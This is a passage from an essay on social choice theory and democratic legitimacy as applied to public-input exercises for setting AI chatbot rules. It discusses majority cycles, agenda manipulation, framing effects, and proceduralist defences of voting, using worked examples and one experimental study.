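Riker believed that cycles were almost everywhere and that we miss them because we seldom know people's full rankings. He relied heavily on a 1976 theorem by the political scientist Richard McKelvey about choices that vary in more than one respect, such as how to divide a budget among several purposes. In McKelvey's model, each possible choice is a point in a space with two or more dimensions. Each voter has a favorite point, prefers points nearer to it, and votes honestly in a series of majority votes between two points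 at a time.

The online explainer *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* summarizes McKelvey's result that if no point is stable against majority challenge, then all points belong to one cycle. From any starting point, some series of majority votes leads to any other point. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, reached nearly the same conclusion from weaker assumptions. People's preferences must be continuous, which roughly means that a tiny change in a policy never causes a sudden change in how much they like it. And no two people may have the same preferences among policies close to one another.

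A budget for AI privacy shows how such a series could work. Three groups of equal size divide 100 points among consent for data use, limits on surveillance, and collecting less data. In this simplified example, each group cares only about its own priority's share. The organizer supports consent and proposes one new budget after another.

| Proposal | Consent | Surveillance limits | Less data | Groups in favor |
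|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | Consent, surveillance |
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 40 | Consent, data |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 0 | Consent, surveillance |
| 4 | 90 | 0 | 10 | Consent, data |
| 5 | 95 | 5 | 0 | Consent, surveillance |

Each proposal wins the votes of two of the three groups, and consent ends up with 95 points, even though two of the three groups prefer the original budget. The organizer wins the groups over one at a time by offering a little to whichever group has just lost everything.

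The trick depends on voters never looking ahead. The surveillance group gains 17 points in the first vote and loses all 50 in the second, and it might have foreseen the loss. The organizer also needs to know what each group wants and have the power to keep making proposals.

But a stable point can be missing even when people's preferences are ordinary. Ingham considers people who like compromises. If they think one budget is at least as good as a second, they prefer a mixture of the two to the second. When the options lie on a single line, such preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner. With two or more dimensions, there is almost never one, and where one exists, a tiny change in people's preferences can remove it. If Ingham's assumption fits the simulated people in the budget study by Anthis and colleagues, a majority of them would nearly always have preferred some other budget to the one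 their agents agreed on.

Mackie replies that the outcomes of actual votes do not move around like this. When voters think ahead, outcomes should stay inside the *uncovered set* (defined in the last part of this section), a group of options that is usually small and near the center of opinion. He reports that when Bianco and colleagues applied this idea to earlier laboratory votes, it predicted 93% of the outcomes, though in several of those experiments the uncovered set was large, which made it easier to predict correctly. Mackie also concedes that when people are only fighting over shares of a fixed sum, the set is about as large as the whole range of their favorite outcomes. The privacy budget is a fight of that kind, so his reply does little to solve the problem there. He adds that some legislatures nonetheless settle such fights by giving everyone a share, perhaps because members care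 about fairness.

Ingham thinks that Mackie confuses repeated reversals of a group's decisions with cycles in its preferences. A group can have cyclical preferences and never reverse a decision. For example, a committee could adopt the neutral summary and keep it for 20 years while 60 of its 100 members would rather have refusal. Stable outcomes in a laboratory are therefore no evidence against cycles in people's preferences. This matters for a public-input exercise because participants usually vote only once, so nobody will see the result cycle, even if a majority would have preferred another option.

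Studies of choices from a short list have found far fewer cycles than Riker expected. Adrian Van Deemen's survey of the research, as reported by Kurrild-Klitgaard, found cycles in about 9% to 10% of 265 collective choices. Malthe Munkøe studied how Danish councils chose 97 mayors after the 2009 local elections and judged that the parties' preferences were probably cyclical in four cases. Mackie goes further and holds that cycles are absent or trivial among mass electorates.

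Van Deemen was more cautious and thought the evidence too thin to settle whether cycles matter in practice. Relatively few of the studies covered small groups such as committees. All of them predate public-input exercises on AI, in which many participants answer questions they have never thought about. A developer could take one in ten as a rough first guess at how often cycles occur, but it would do better to check for cycles in the rankings it has.

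### Manipulation that nobody can detect

A company could try to avoid the disagreement between methods by announcing in advance that it will use the Borda count and defining the popular will as whatever that count picks. Dowding calls this the weak form of populism. Riker objects that the company still can't know whether people voted honestly.

In the vote on political questions, O leads N by only 5 points under the Borda count. Suppose 10 of the 40 people who rank N first, O second and R third put O last instead. O falls to 100 points, R rises to 95, and N wins with 105. The 10 people get their favorite rule by lying, and their ballots look the same as those of people who sincerely dislike chatbot opinions. But if all 40 do this, R wins with 125 points, and they get the rule they like least.

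The Borda count isn't unusual in this respect. Riker drew on a result by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, who showed that with three or more possible winners, any method short of dictatorship sometimes rewards dishonest voting. Dowding notes one exception, drawing a single ballot at random and following it.

Whoever writes the option list can manipulate the result too. Dowding gives the example of a reception where the caterer will serve only one drink. Five business school guests rank beer first and coffee second. Four teetotal theologians rank coffee first and beer last. With six drinks on the list, coffee wins the Borda count by 40 points to 25. An organizer who wants alcohol then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school guests rank all four between beer and coffee, and the theologians rank them below beer. Beer now wins by 61 to 56, although nobody has changed their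 mind about beer or coffee. If the theologians notice, they can move beer to the bottom of their ballots, and coffee wins again by 56 to 45.

Mackie spends much of his book arguing that this seldom happens in politics, and he re-examines the historical episodes that Riker used as evidence. In the most famous case, Riker claimed that Abraham Lincoln broke up the Democrats' winning coalition by putting slavery on the political agenda, and that the outcome of the 1860 election was arbitrary. Mackie rejects that claim and nearly all of Riker's other cases. Dowding, who defends Riker on other points, considers this the best part of the book. In his summary of Mackie's view, politicians may try to control the agenda, but nobody has shown that they succeed, because their rivals are too shrewd to be fooled.

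Dowding offers a counterexample that Mackie chose not to discuss. Charles Plott and Michael Levine designed the agenda for a flying club's decision about which plane to buy, and this influenced the outcome. Dowding thinks they succeeded because they knew more than the other members.

A public-input exercise resembles the flying club more than it resembles a legislature. The organizers choose the options, and the participants have no experienced rivals to warn them about what is missing. So even if Mackie is right about parliaments, his main reason for optimism doesn't carry over. Dishonest voting seems a smaller worry. Each of 1,000 recruited strangers has little influence on the result and doesn't know how the others will vote, so it would be hard to plan a useful lie. (An organized campaign on an open website would be another matter.)

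Mackie also replies to Riker that even if any single vote might have been manipulated without our noticing, it doesn't follow that all votes might have been. Dowding agrees that Riker sometimes makes this inference and compares it to a man who once mishears his wife and concludes that he can never know what she says. Mackie's reply works well for democracy as a whole, which can survive some misleading results, but it helps less when a developer has held one vote and wants to know whether to trust it.

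### From instability to meaninglessness

Riker's conclusion does not follow from instability alone, as the philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986). A result is unstable if some majority would replace it. Calling it meaningless is a much stronger claim, that it gives no information about what people want. That would be true if every option had the same chance of winning whatever people preferred, but McKelvey's theorem does not show this. The theorem establishes that a path of majority votes exists between any two points, but not that anyone will find the path or follow it.

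Suppose the organizers of the vote on political questions add a fourth rule, that the chatbot should insult anyone who asks one, and all 100 people rank it last. The other three rules still form a cycle, so the winner among them is arbitrary. But the insulting rule loses every pairwise vote and cannot win under any familiar voting method. If the neutral summary wins, the developer learns that it is one of three serious contenders, but not that the public prefers it to the other two.

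Ingham thinks people who debate how often cycles occur miss a deeper problem, which remains even if cycles are rare. He compares citizens who don't make policy themselves to a passenger in a taxi. The passenger controls where the taxi goes if the driver would have gone somewhere else had the passenger wanted to. By the same reasoning, the public controls a chatbot's behavior indirectly only if the developer would have trained it differently had people wanted something different. To say how the training would have differed, we need a rule that covers all the preferences people might have had, including cyclical ones.

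According to Ingham, any such rule has at least one of three faults: it treats people unequally, it sometimes chooses an option that everyone thinks is worse than another, or it sometimes switches from one option to another just after the first has gained support against the second.

The Borda count has the last of these faults. It picks O in the vote on political questions. Suppose that the 35 people who rank O first come to prefer N to R, and that 10 of the 25 who rank R first come to prefer O to N. The number of people who prefer O to N rises from 35 to 45, yet N now wins by 130 points to 120. O loses because the 35 people, who still rank it first, changed how they rank the other two rules.

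This is a good argument against saying that the public controls a chatbot's behavior just because one exercise produced a clear winner. It has less force against the more modest claim that the participants favored that winner. In the fasting example, warning first (B) beats both refusing and answering freely. That 100 other people might have had cyclical preferences doesn't seem to change the fact that these 100 favor B. But a developer who wants to treat "follow the public" as a standing duty needs to decide what the duty requires when no option beats each of the others.

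### If voting only removes officials

Riker still defended democracy. He thought elections are valuable because voters can remove officials who oppress them or do their jobs badly. Voters don't need a coherent popular will to do this, and he called their power "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto".

Mackie argues that this fallback fails for the same reasons as populism. In the chapter *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, he claims that if votes are arbitrary and meaningless, Riker's liberalism amounts to removing officials at random. He also thinks that any reason for wanting to remove them must appeal to the public good or the will of the people, which Riker has rejected. Coleman and Ferejohn had raised a similar doubt in 1986.

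Ingham imagines an election in which officials roll 100 dice after the votes are in, and the incumbent loses only if a challenger has a majority and every die shows a six. This absurd system satisfies Riker's definition because voters can remove the incumbent. Ingham then repairs the definition by requiring that any majority be able to remove an official for certain. Even so, all the candidates might come from one privileged class and share the same unpopular views, so voters could keep replacing their rulers without changing the policies.

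Dowding defends Riker by returning to the difference between arbitrary and random. Even if no election result reflects a popular will, officials have a reason to behave well if good ones are somewhat more likely than bad ones to keep their jobs. This seems logically right, though the link between behaving well and keeping office may be weak in practice. In *Democracy for Realists*, Achen and Bartels describe election outcomes as "essentially random" and conclude that voters do not control policy even indirectly.

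The fallback barely applies to public-input exercises, because the participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises could not remove anyone from either company. Users can switch to another chatbot, which gives developers some reason to avoid unpopular rules, but they can do that without any exercise. On Riker's view, then, these exercises might be useful market research, but they would have no democratic function.

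A developer could create something closer to Riker's veto by letting a panel accept or reject each rule that it proposes. A single vote between two options can't produce a cycle, but the developer would still control the agenda. If the chatbot now gives neutral summaries, the panel will approve a change to refusal by 60 to 40, then a change from refusal to the chatbot's opinion by 75 to 25, and then a return to neutral summaries by 65 to 35. The panel can block any of these changes in the opposite direction, but the developer can reach any of the three rules from any starting point by proposing changes in the right order.

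### Framing effects

Riker assumed that each person has a complete and consistent ranking, and he located the problem in combining the rankings. The political scientist Larry Bartels disputes that assumption in his essay "Democracy with Attitudes". A shorter version, *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?* (Bartels 2003), argues that citizens have real attitudes, but that these are too incomplete and too sensitive to context to count as preferences. If Bartels is right, asking about a policy in different words can produce contradictory majorities, and no counting method can fix this.

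Bartels's most striking evidence comes from the General Social Surveys of 1984, 1985 and 1986, in which random groups of Americans answered questions about government spending. Between 20% and 25% thought the government spent too little on "welfare", while between 63% and 65% thought it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Bartels regards these as two names for the same programs and finds no principled way to decide which answer is the public's.

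The same problem affects real votes. In 1997 Houston held a referendum on affirmative action, the practice of giving some preference to women and minorities in city contracts and hiring. The original proposal would have banned discrimination and "preferential treatment", and polls suggested it would pass. The city council reworded it to ask whether to ban affirmative action. The legal effect was the same, but voters rejected the ban by 55% to 45%.

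A result that changes with the wording is a bigger problem for a developer than a majority cycle. When participants' honest rankings form a cycle, organizers can still measure each majority and see how the cycle arises. When the wording changes which option the majority prefers, organizers have no fixed set of rankings to analyze.

But some of Bartels's examples of framing effects are weaker than others. In surveys from the 1970s, 44% to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, while only about half as many would "forbid" it. Neither wording produced a majority for a ban, so a developer who wanted to know whether most people supported one would have got the same answer both times. Menu-sensitivity depends on whether the collective result changes, and a shift in percentages often doesn't change it.

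In other cases one of the two questions is better. In 1950, 36% of Americans thought the United States should let in communist newspaper reporters. Among people who had first been asked whether Russia should let in American reporters, the figure was 73%. Bartels suspects most observers would trust the second figure more, because the earlier question brought up a relevant consideration, fairness between the two countries. He then asks which other considerations the survey should have brought up, and how anyone could decide when to stop. This is a difficult problem, but it doesn't rule out judging one question more informative than another.

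Sometimes people also answer differently because the meaning of an option has changed. Dowding discusses someone who ranks cold war above hot war and hot war above disarmament. When hot war is impossible, the same person prefers disarmament to cold war. Her preference reverses because she had expected the enemy to attack if her country disarmed. Without that threat, "disarmament" no longer means surrender. Dowding concludes that we should look for such a change in meaning before we call somebody's preferences inconsistent.

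A chatbot's refusal to discuss politics may likewise seem restrained when the alternative is an opinion, but evasive when the alternative is a neutral summary, so a person who likes it on one list and dislikes it on the other may be consistent. But organizers would need to ask participants what they took the option to mean before assuming this, and the two names for welfare suggest that they will sometimes find no difference in meaning that could justify the change in answers.

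### What remains without a single winner

Suppose that people's rankings are honest and reasonably steady, but the resulting majorities form a cycle. The developer still knows which option the majority prefers in each pair. These pairwise majorities don't depend on the counting method or, as long as people's preferences stay the same, on which other options are on the list.

They also show how much opposition each rule would face. In the vote on political questions, if the developer adopts refusal, as many as 75 people agree on another rule they would have preferred. That number falls to 65 if the developer adopts the chatbot's opinion and 60 if it adopts the neutral summary. This is a reason to favor the neutral summary, which the Schulze method, used by the Habermolt website, would also pick. But choosing the rule with the smallest majority against it is itself another counting method.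 The Borda count still picks the chatbot's opinion, so Riker could repeat his complaint.

The opposition will not always be so evenly spread. Ingham points out that when there are at least as many options as people, every option can have an alternative that all but one person prefers. With 100 participants and 100 possible rules, 99 people might prefer the same alternative to whichever rule the developer chose.

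Social choice theorists have tried to narrow the options without naming one winner. The *top cycle* is the smallest group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that option. In the vote on political questions, the top cycle contains all three options, N, O and R, so it doesn't narrow the choice. If the insulting chatbot were added, the top cycle would exclude it because it loses to all three.

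The top cycle can also include very bad options. Suppose the organizers add a rule that the chatbot should give its opinion but never explain it (P), and everyone ranks P just below O.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | N | O | P | R |
| 35 | O | P | R | N |
| 25 | R | N | O | P |

All 100 people prefer O to P. Yet P beats R by 75 to 25, R beats N, and N beats O, so P belongs to the top cycle. P wins if the organizers put N against O, then the winner against R, and then that winner against P. McKelvey proved more generally that an agenda of pairwise votes can end at an option that everyone likes less than some other option.

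The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers, which here are N, O and R but not P. One option *covers* another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. O covers P because O beats both P and R, the only option that P beats. N beats O but doesn't cover it, because O beats R and N does not.

The uncovered set rules out P, the unexplained opinion, but does not narrow the original choice among O, N and R. That is less than a popular will, but more than Riker's word "meaningless" suggests. A developer could justifiably say that the public rejected P, but not that it chose O over N and R.

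Ingham instead locates popular control in what majorities can do. If a policy needs the consent of a majority, any majority can block it by voting against it. This remains true when preferences form a cycle, just as a driver going in circles still controls the car. Ingham later developed this idea into a theory of rule by multiple majorities, in which many overlapping majorities share control and no single one speaks for the people.

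The idea works well for the vote on political questions if the vote is binding. Under plurality rule, any 51 people can make a listed rule win by all voting for it. The 60 who prefer R to N could secure R, the 65 who prefer N to O could secure N, and the 75 who prefer O to R could secure O. These majorities overlap, so they can't all succeed, and the theory doesn't determine which of them should. Each still has real power, but none can secure a rule that the organizers left off the list.

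In the exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, however, the participants only advised, and the companies decided what to do with the results. Ingham argues that Riker's attack on the popular will does the most damage to arrangements of this kind. People who decide a matter themselves control it even if their preferences don't add up to a coherent will. Advisers have control if the decision-maker responds to what they want as a group, but Riker called the idea of what a group wants empty. A developer who keeps the final say therefore needs a stable result more than one who lets the participants decide.

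## Can a fair procedure give authority to a result that another option list would have changed?

Riker attacked the idea that a vote reveals what the people, as a body, already want. Many defenders of democracy never relied on that idea. *Proceduralists* hold that a collective decision gets its authority from the fairness of the process that produced it. If two children toss a coin for the last slice of cake, the loser has to put up with the result, even though the toss didn't reveal a rightful owner and could easily have gone the other way.

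This offers a way to defend a result that depends on the option list. In the vote on political questions, the Borda count picks the chatbot's opinion (O) from the full list, but it would have picked the neutral summary (N) if the organizers had left out refusal (R). Nobody held an exercise with the shorter list, though, and a proceduralist asks whether the exercise that took place was fair to the people in it.

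### Equal respect among people who disagree

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave a well-known version of this view in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He starts from two facts about modern societies, which he calls the circumstances of politics. Citizens feel that they need a common decision or course of action, and they disagree about what it should be (Latham-Gambi, *The Circumstances of Politics*). They could let one person's view stand as the group's, roughly as Thomas Hobbes proposed. Majority voting instead gives each person's view equal weight in deciding which becomes the group's. Waldron concludes that this is "a way of respecting persons" and not only a useful technique for getting people to act together (quoted in Eisgruber, *Democracy and Disagreement*, 2002).

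Waldron's argument doesn't need a popular will. The group votes because its members want different things, and they owe each other respect whether or not their preferences add up to anything coherent. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, separates outcome-related reasons for using a decision procedure from process-related ones. Outcome-related reasons concern how good the decisions are likely to be, while process-related reasons concern how the procedure treats the people involved. Riker's attack on the popular will leaves the process-related reasons standing. (Waldron does care about outcomes. A passage in *Waldron on Democracy* warns theorists of democracy against "a pure proceduralist's nonchalance" about individual rights.)

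Waldron's argument depends on the need for a common decision, and a chatbot may not create that need. If a developer can add a setting for political questions, the 40 people who like neutral summaries, the 35 who want opinions and the 25 who prefer refusal can each get what they want, and no group has to outvote the others. His reasoning applies to choices that a setting can't divide up, such as the default for people who never open the menu, or how to handle requests whose answers could hurt someone other than the user.

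The philosopher Thomas Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from a principle of public equality in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He thinks institutions should advance everyone's interests equally, and that people should be able to *see* that they do. People's judgments are fallible and tend to favor their own interests, so almost any policy will look unequal to somebody. But everyone can see that each person had an equal say in making it. Christiano concludes that people have a duty to comply, because someone who sets the decision aside on the grounds that they know better is treating the others as inferiors. The duty ends if the majority takes away some people's votes or basic liberties, and it weakens when the same minority keeps losing.

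Niko Kolodny goes further in his two-part article *Rule Over None* (2014). He rejects the idea that democracy is valuable because it makes decisions match what people want. He is concerned instead with social inferiority. If some people have more power than others over decisions that govern everyone, the rest stand below them, as a servant stands below even a kind master. An equal opportunity to influence the decisions prevents this.

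A majority cycle doesn't by itself violate any of these ideals, because it gives no participant extra weight and doesn't make anyone superior to the others. Waldron, Christiano and Kolodny could therefore all accept O from the longer list or N from the shorter one, as long as the organizers settled the list and the counting rule beforehand without trying to favor a result. Writing the list may itself give the organizers too much power, but that concern about fairness applies to stable results too.

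Kolodny's version raises a different problem. The hundred participants have equal influence over the result, but the company has far more influence than any of them over what the chatbot does. If the company can discard the result, the participants' equal votes don't reduce its greater influence. Most users also had no vote. Random selection could give them all an equal chance of one, which has some value, but a company that screens its sample or reserves a veto can't claim that everyone had equal influence over the model.

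### Votes on more than two options

Waldron's case for majority voting is strongest when there are two options. His *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?* defines majority decision as a way of settling a binary choice, such as yes or no. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively to votes. The last condition means that extra support never hurts an option and is enough to break a tie.

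Once there are three options, more than one voting method fits the ideal of equal weight, and majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Waldron accepts that defenders of majority voting should take this sort of incoherence seriously. But he also reports an argument from *Law and Public Choice*, by the legal scholars Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey, that if majority voting inevitably produces chaos, appeal courts must suffer from it too, because judges also decide by majority. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to move decisions from voters to a panel of judges, or to company staff who would vote among themselves. It doesn't answer a proposal to let a single executive decide, because one person may rank the options consistently without having any democratic claim.

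Organizers who want a neutral order of votes could choose it by lot. In the vote on political questions, the rule left out of the first vote always wins. If the organizers draw lots to decide which rule that will be, N, O and R each have a one-in-three chance of winning. The rules would have the same chances if the organizers picked one at random without holding a vote.

### The coin-flip objection

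The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997) and *Democratic Authority* (2008) that fairness alone can't explain democratic authority, because a coin flip is also fair. It favors neither option and gives everyone equal influence, because no one has any. It would still be fair if it followed a long public debate in which everyone had an equal chance to speak. If only fairness mattered, we would have no reason to prefer counting the votes.

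Waldron replies that majority voting gives each person's view the *greatest* weight compatible with the same weight for everyone else, while a coin flip gives every view no weight. In May's terms, a coin flip treats all voters alike and all options alike but doesn't respond to votes. Kolodny has a weaker case against the coin flip, at least if all he wants is that nobody should have more influence than anybody else.

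Estlund could ask why responsiveness to people's views should matter unless those views are likely to be worth something on the specific question they are asked.

That challenge can be answered without relying on anyone's wisdom. If all but one member of a family hate the beach, drawing lots for the holiday would treat their wishes as if they didn't count. Taking people's wishes into account can be a form of respect even when it doesn't lead to a better holiday.

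But this answer covers only the part of a result that the votes influence. If the organizers add the insulting rule that all 100 people rank last, a draw from the hat has a one-in-four chance of picking it. It can't win a pairwise vote, because everyone votes against it. Among N, O and R, however, a vote in random order does no better than the hat. A proceduralist can say that the participants rejected the insulting rule together, but respect for their votes doesn't explain why the developer should follow one of the other three rules rather than another.

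Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, describes Waldron as holding that political justification can't go beyond fair majority procedures in large, diverse and deliberative bodies, because anything more substantive fails to respect reasonable disagreement. This standard is more demanding than a coin flip or an exercise in which strangers rank options alone on a website. But people also disagree about procedures. The 35 people who rank O first have a reason to favor the Borda count, and the 40 who rank N first have a reason to favor plurality rule. If disagreement prevents us from appealing to the right answer, it is hard to see why it doesn't also prevent us from appealing to the right way of counting.

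### Epistemic proceduralism

Estlund's amended view, *epistemic proceduralism*, keeps the fair procedure and adds a requirement about accuracy. On this view, a democratic decision has authority because it comes from a procedure that tends to do better than chance at finding the right answer, and because all reasonable points of view can accept that it does. Some people may well know more than others about how chatbots should behave, but reasonable people disagree about who they are, so rule by experts fails the requirement of acceptability.

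Estlund compares this to a jury trial. A jailer has a duty to hold a prisoner whom a jury properly convicted, even if the jury made a mistake, but would have no such duty if the jurors had tossed a coin. So the procedure gives authority even to wrong decisions, but only because it is good at avoiding mistakes. Mackie also combines fairness with accuracy, using John Rawls's example of criminal justice, where we want a system that treats suspects equally and, among such systems, the one that best tells the guilty from the innocent.

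Mackie doubts that this rescues voting from Riker, and the vote on political questions supports that doubt. If refusal is the best rule, pairwise voting in a random order selects it a third of the time, the same as chance, and the Borda count never selects it with these ballots. If O is the best rule, the Borda count selects it if R is on the list, but not otherwise.

Estlund could reply that authority depends on how well the procedure performs in general, not in one awkward case. I think the jury example weakens that reply.

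If a court learned that a verdict had depended on the order in which the clerk read out the charges, we would expect a new trial, however reliable juries usually are. When a result depends on that kind of detail, it is evidence that the procedure isn't tracking anything about the question. In the fasting example, by contrast, warning first (B) beats both rivals head to head, so the order of the votes makes no difference, and the result could be evidence of which answer is best.

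Epistemic proceduralism also depends on there being a right answer. That seems plausible for fasting, where some responses put people in more danger than others. It is less obvious for a chatbot's manner when it answers political questions. Anyone who thinks this is a matter of taste has to appeal to fairness again, and so still faces the problem of the hat.

### Reasons that end in a choice

In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), the political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn accept that a vote often fails to identify a best option, and they look for authority in the reasons a decision-maker can give. They open with the US Supreme Court's attempts to deal with gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to hurt one party. In two cases, from 1986 and 2004, justices and litigants proposed at least six standards for a fair map. The standards could conflict, and in 2004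 four of the nine justices concluded that no court could apply any of them. Patty and Penn conclude instead that such conflicts are the reason we need government, and that a government that can't find the best choice still owes its citizens a justification for the one it makes.

They call a choice "legitimate" when it has the right kind of justification. They ask why citizens *should* respect and obey such a choice, so their sense of legitimacy is closer to authority than to permissibility.

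The theory has three parts: a set of feasible options, a principle for comparing them in pairs, and a sequence of options that ends in the choice. The principle may contain cycles. According to Nou's review, *The Possible Dream*, each step in the sequence has to be consistent with the principle, later steps have to follow from earlier ones, and the justification has to explain why it leaves some options out. If the principle is majority preference, we can apply these conditions as follows:

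- Each option in the sequence must beat every option that comes before it.
- Every option outside the sequence must lose to at least one option inside it.

In the vote on political questions, each of the three rules has a sequence that works.

| Final choice | Sequence | Why the other rule is left out |
|---|---|---|
| N | O, then N, which beats it 65 to 35 | R loses to O, 75 to 25 |
| O | R, then O, which beats it 75 to 25 | N loses to R, 60 to 40 |
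| R | N, then R, which beats it 60 to 40 | O loses to N, 65 to 35 |

A longer sequence fails because if the organizers start with R, move to O and then to N, they end with a rule that loses to R. A sequence containing only N also fails, because R beats N and nothing in the sequence beats R.

Not every choice passes. In the earlier example where the organizers add an unexplained opinion (P), P fails. It beats only R, so the longest sequence that can end in P is R followed by P. O beats both, so the organizers have no reason to leave O out. The insulting rule fails because it beats nothing. In the fasting example, only B passes. Patty and Penn claim that a justification always exists for some option, "though not for every possible choice".

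This suggests that organizers could test robustness by asking whether their reasons for accepting the winner would still hold if they added an option, rather than the usual question of whether the winner would change. If they leave out R and N beats O, they can restore R without weakening the case for N, because O beats R. If they offer only R and P, P wins by 75 to 25, but its justification fails once somebody mentions O. In the fasting example, the justification for B also fails when somebody suggests that the chatbot first ask why the user wants to know, because 70 people would like that answer most and none of the original answers beats it.

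### What the publisher of a result would owe

Patty and Penn (2014), in the chapter *A Social Choice Theory of Legitimacy*, argue that an observer might reasonably demand to know how the decision-maker reached the choice, so it isn't enough that some justification exists. A company that announced a rule would therefore have to publish its principle, the options it considered, the comparison behind each step, and its reason for leaving out other options.

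The company could report that 65 of 100 participants preferred the neutral summary to chatbot opinions, and that it set refusal aside because 75 preferred opinions to refusal. It couldn't report that the public prefers neutral summaries to refusal, because 60 of the 100 participants preferred refusal.

It also matters when the reasons are given. Patty and Penn apply their theory to courts, Congress and federal agencies, and Nou finds it most persuasive for agencies. American law requires an agency to rely on the reasons it gave when it acted. Hard look review, a doctrine Nou faults the book for omitting, also requires the agency to explain why it rejected particular alternatives. An AI company resembles an agency more than a legislature, since its staff make rules for many people who didn't elect them. If the staff pick a rule for commercial reasons and later find a sequence of majorities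 that ends in it, that sequence doesn't justify their choice.

The 60 people who prefer R to N may still feel cheated. The company set R aside because R loses to O, but it rejected O too. The 60 could write an equally good justification for R. Patty and Penn's theory explains why the company may adopt any of the three rules, but not why it should adopt N in particular. A fair procedure could fill this gap. For instance, the organizers could commit in advance to choosing among the justifiable rules by lot. Nobody could then complain that someone had rigged the final choice, and the lottery would be easier to defend than one that replaced the vote, because the votes would already have kept out P and the insults.

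Nou also points out that the theory starts from a large assumption. Patty and Penn take the principle for ranking options as given and stay neutral about what it should be, so it could be wealth maximization or the preference of a supermajority. They acknowledge this in the chapter *Principles and Legitimate Choice*, where they deliberately set aside how a group arrives at its principle. A later chapter of *Social Choice and Legitimacy* compares this with the way game theorists take players' preferences as given when working out how they might play.

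That assumption hides much of the difficulty in a public-input exercise. Only O passes if the principle is the Borda score on the full list, and only N passes if the score is calculated without R. If the principle is that cheaper rules are better, the company can justify its choice without asking the public. The justification can claim to be democratic only if the principle comes from the participants' own comparisons. Majority preference is a good candidate because, if people's preferences stay the same, changing the list doesn't change which of two options a majority prefers. But somebody still has to choose that principle, preferably before seeing the ballots.

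### Majorities that can lose next time

The 60 people who prefer refusal might accept neutral summaries more readily if they had a real chance of reversing the decision later. The political scientist Anthony McGann thinks this possibility makes majority cycles valuable. Constitutions often require more than a simple majority for important changes, supposedly to protect minorities. In *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, McGann (2004) argues that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other system, because it gives people the most ways to overturn a decision that hurts them.

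McGann's earlier working paper, *The tyranny of the super majority* (2002), gives an example with eight voters in groups of three, three and two. When five votes are enough, any two groups can form a majority, so even the smallest group has bargaining power. If six votes are needed, the only two groups that can pass anything together are the larger ones. The smallest group loses its influence because it can no longer help either of them overturn a compromise they have made.

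McGann proves more generally that raising the number of votes needed to change a decision can never improve the worst outcome a voter might be stuck with, and may make it worse. This is because a higher threshold removes some of the ways to overturn a decision and adds none. Suppose the vote on political questions required 67 votes for a change. The 60 people who prefer R to N could not replace N with R, and the 65 who prefer N to O could not replace O with N. The cycle would disappear, but only because N or O would survive if it were already in force.

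Under simple majority rule, an excluded group can break up the winning coalition by offering one of its members a better deal. Winners who foresee this have a reason to include others from the start. McGann adds that a minority that cares intensely about one issue can get its way there by trading its votes on issues that matter less to it.

Mackie objects to an earlier version of the argument by Nicholas Miller, whose work McGann builds on. Mackie argues that if cycles let any minority turn a loss into a win, they also let extreme and unpopular policies win, and people would resent that more than they would value their own chance of winning. If outcomes stay near the center, as Mackie thinks they do, an extreme minority never wins outright. McGann accepts that outcomes tend to stay near the center, so the objection weakens the promise that every loser can one day win. It weakens the claim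 about bargaining less, because a group can get concessions on what it cares about most without winning everything.

Either way, the protection depends on another vote, and training a model doesn't include one. Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises answered as individuals and couldn't form coalitions or trade support on one rule for support on another. Companies do retrain their models and revise their rules, but they decide when to reopen a question. Until then, the existing rule stays in force however many people have turned against it. This resembles the arrangement McGann criticizes, except that even a unanimous public couldn't force a change.

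He also warns that a law's effects can change even if the law doesn't, because officials reinterpret it and technology changes. A rule requiring neutral summaries might work well while people ask a chatbot questions, but it could have quite different effects once the same model writes their letters to members of Congress.

A company could restore some of the protection by committing to regular, binding votes. The three rules could then take turns, and after three votes each of the 100 people would have had their favorite rule for one period and their least favorite for another. That may be fairer than giving 40 people their favorite indefinitely. But an AI whose rule kept changing would be irritating to use, and whoever chose the challenger each time would still control the order.

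### Accepting a decision without a duty to follow it

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision *losers' consent*. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system could increase it. They asked 181 people in the United States, recruited through the research participant website Prolific, to vote on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly favoring domestic applicants over foreign ones.

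The experiment varied two things independently. About half of the participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and their views on work. About half saw a visualization of the other people interviewed, arranged by their level of support for the proposal as predicted by an AI model. These participants had to explore three profiles of people with differing views, including recordings of those people talking about their experiences. One group of 47 did neither and saw only the proposals and the decisions.

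Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them, as the researchers had arranged. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a set of profiles in which most people opposed it, while opponents saw a set in which most people favored it.

Among people who had not done the interview, those who saw the visualization trusted the decisions more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and reported understanding them better, by 0.77. They were also more willing to abide by the decisions, by 0.34 standard deviations, but the evidence for this was weaker (*p* = 0.06). Their views on the policies did not change meaningfully. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations among those who didn't see the visualization, but it reduced the visualization's effect on trust by 0.53, to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview may have felt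 more invested and so reacted worse to losing.

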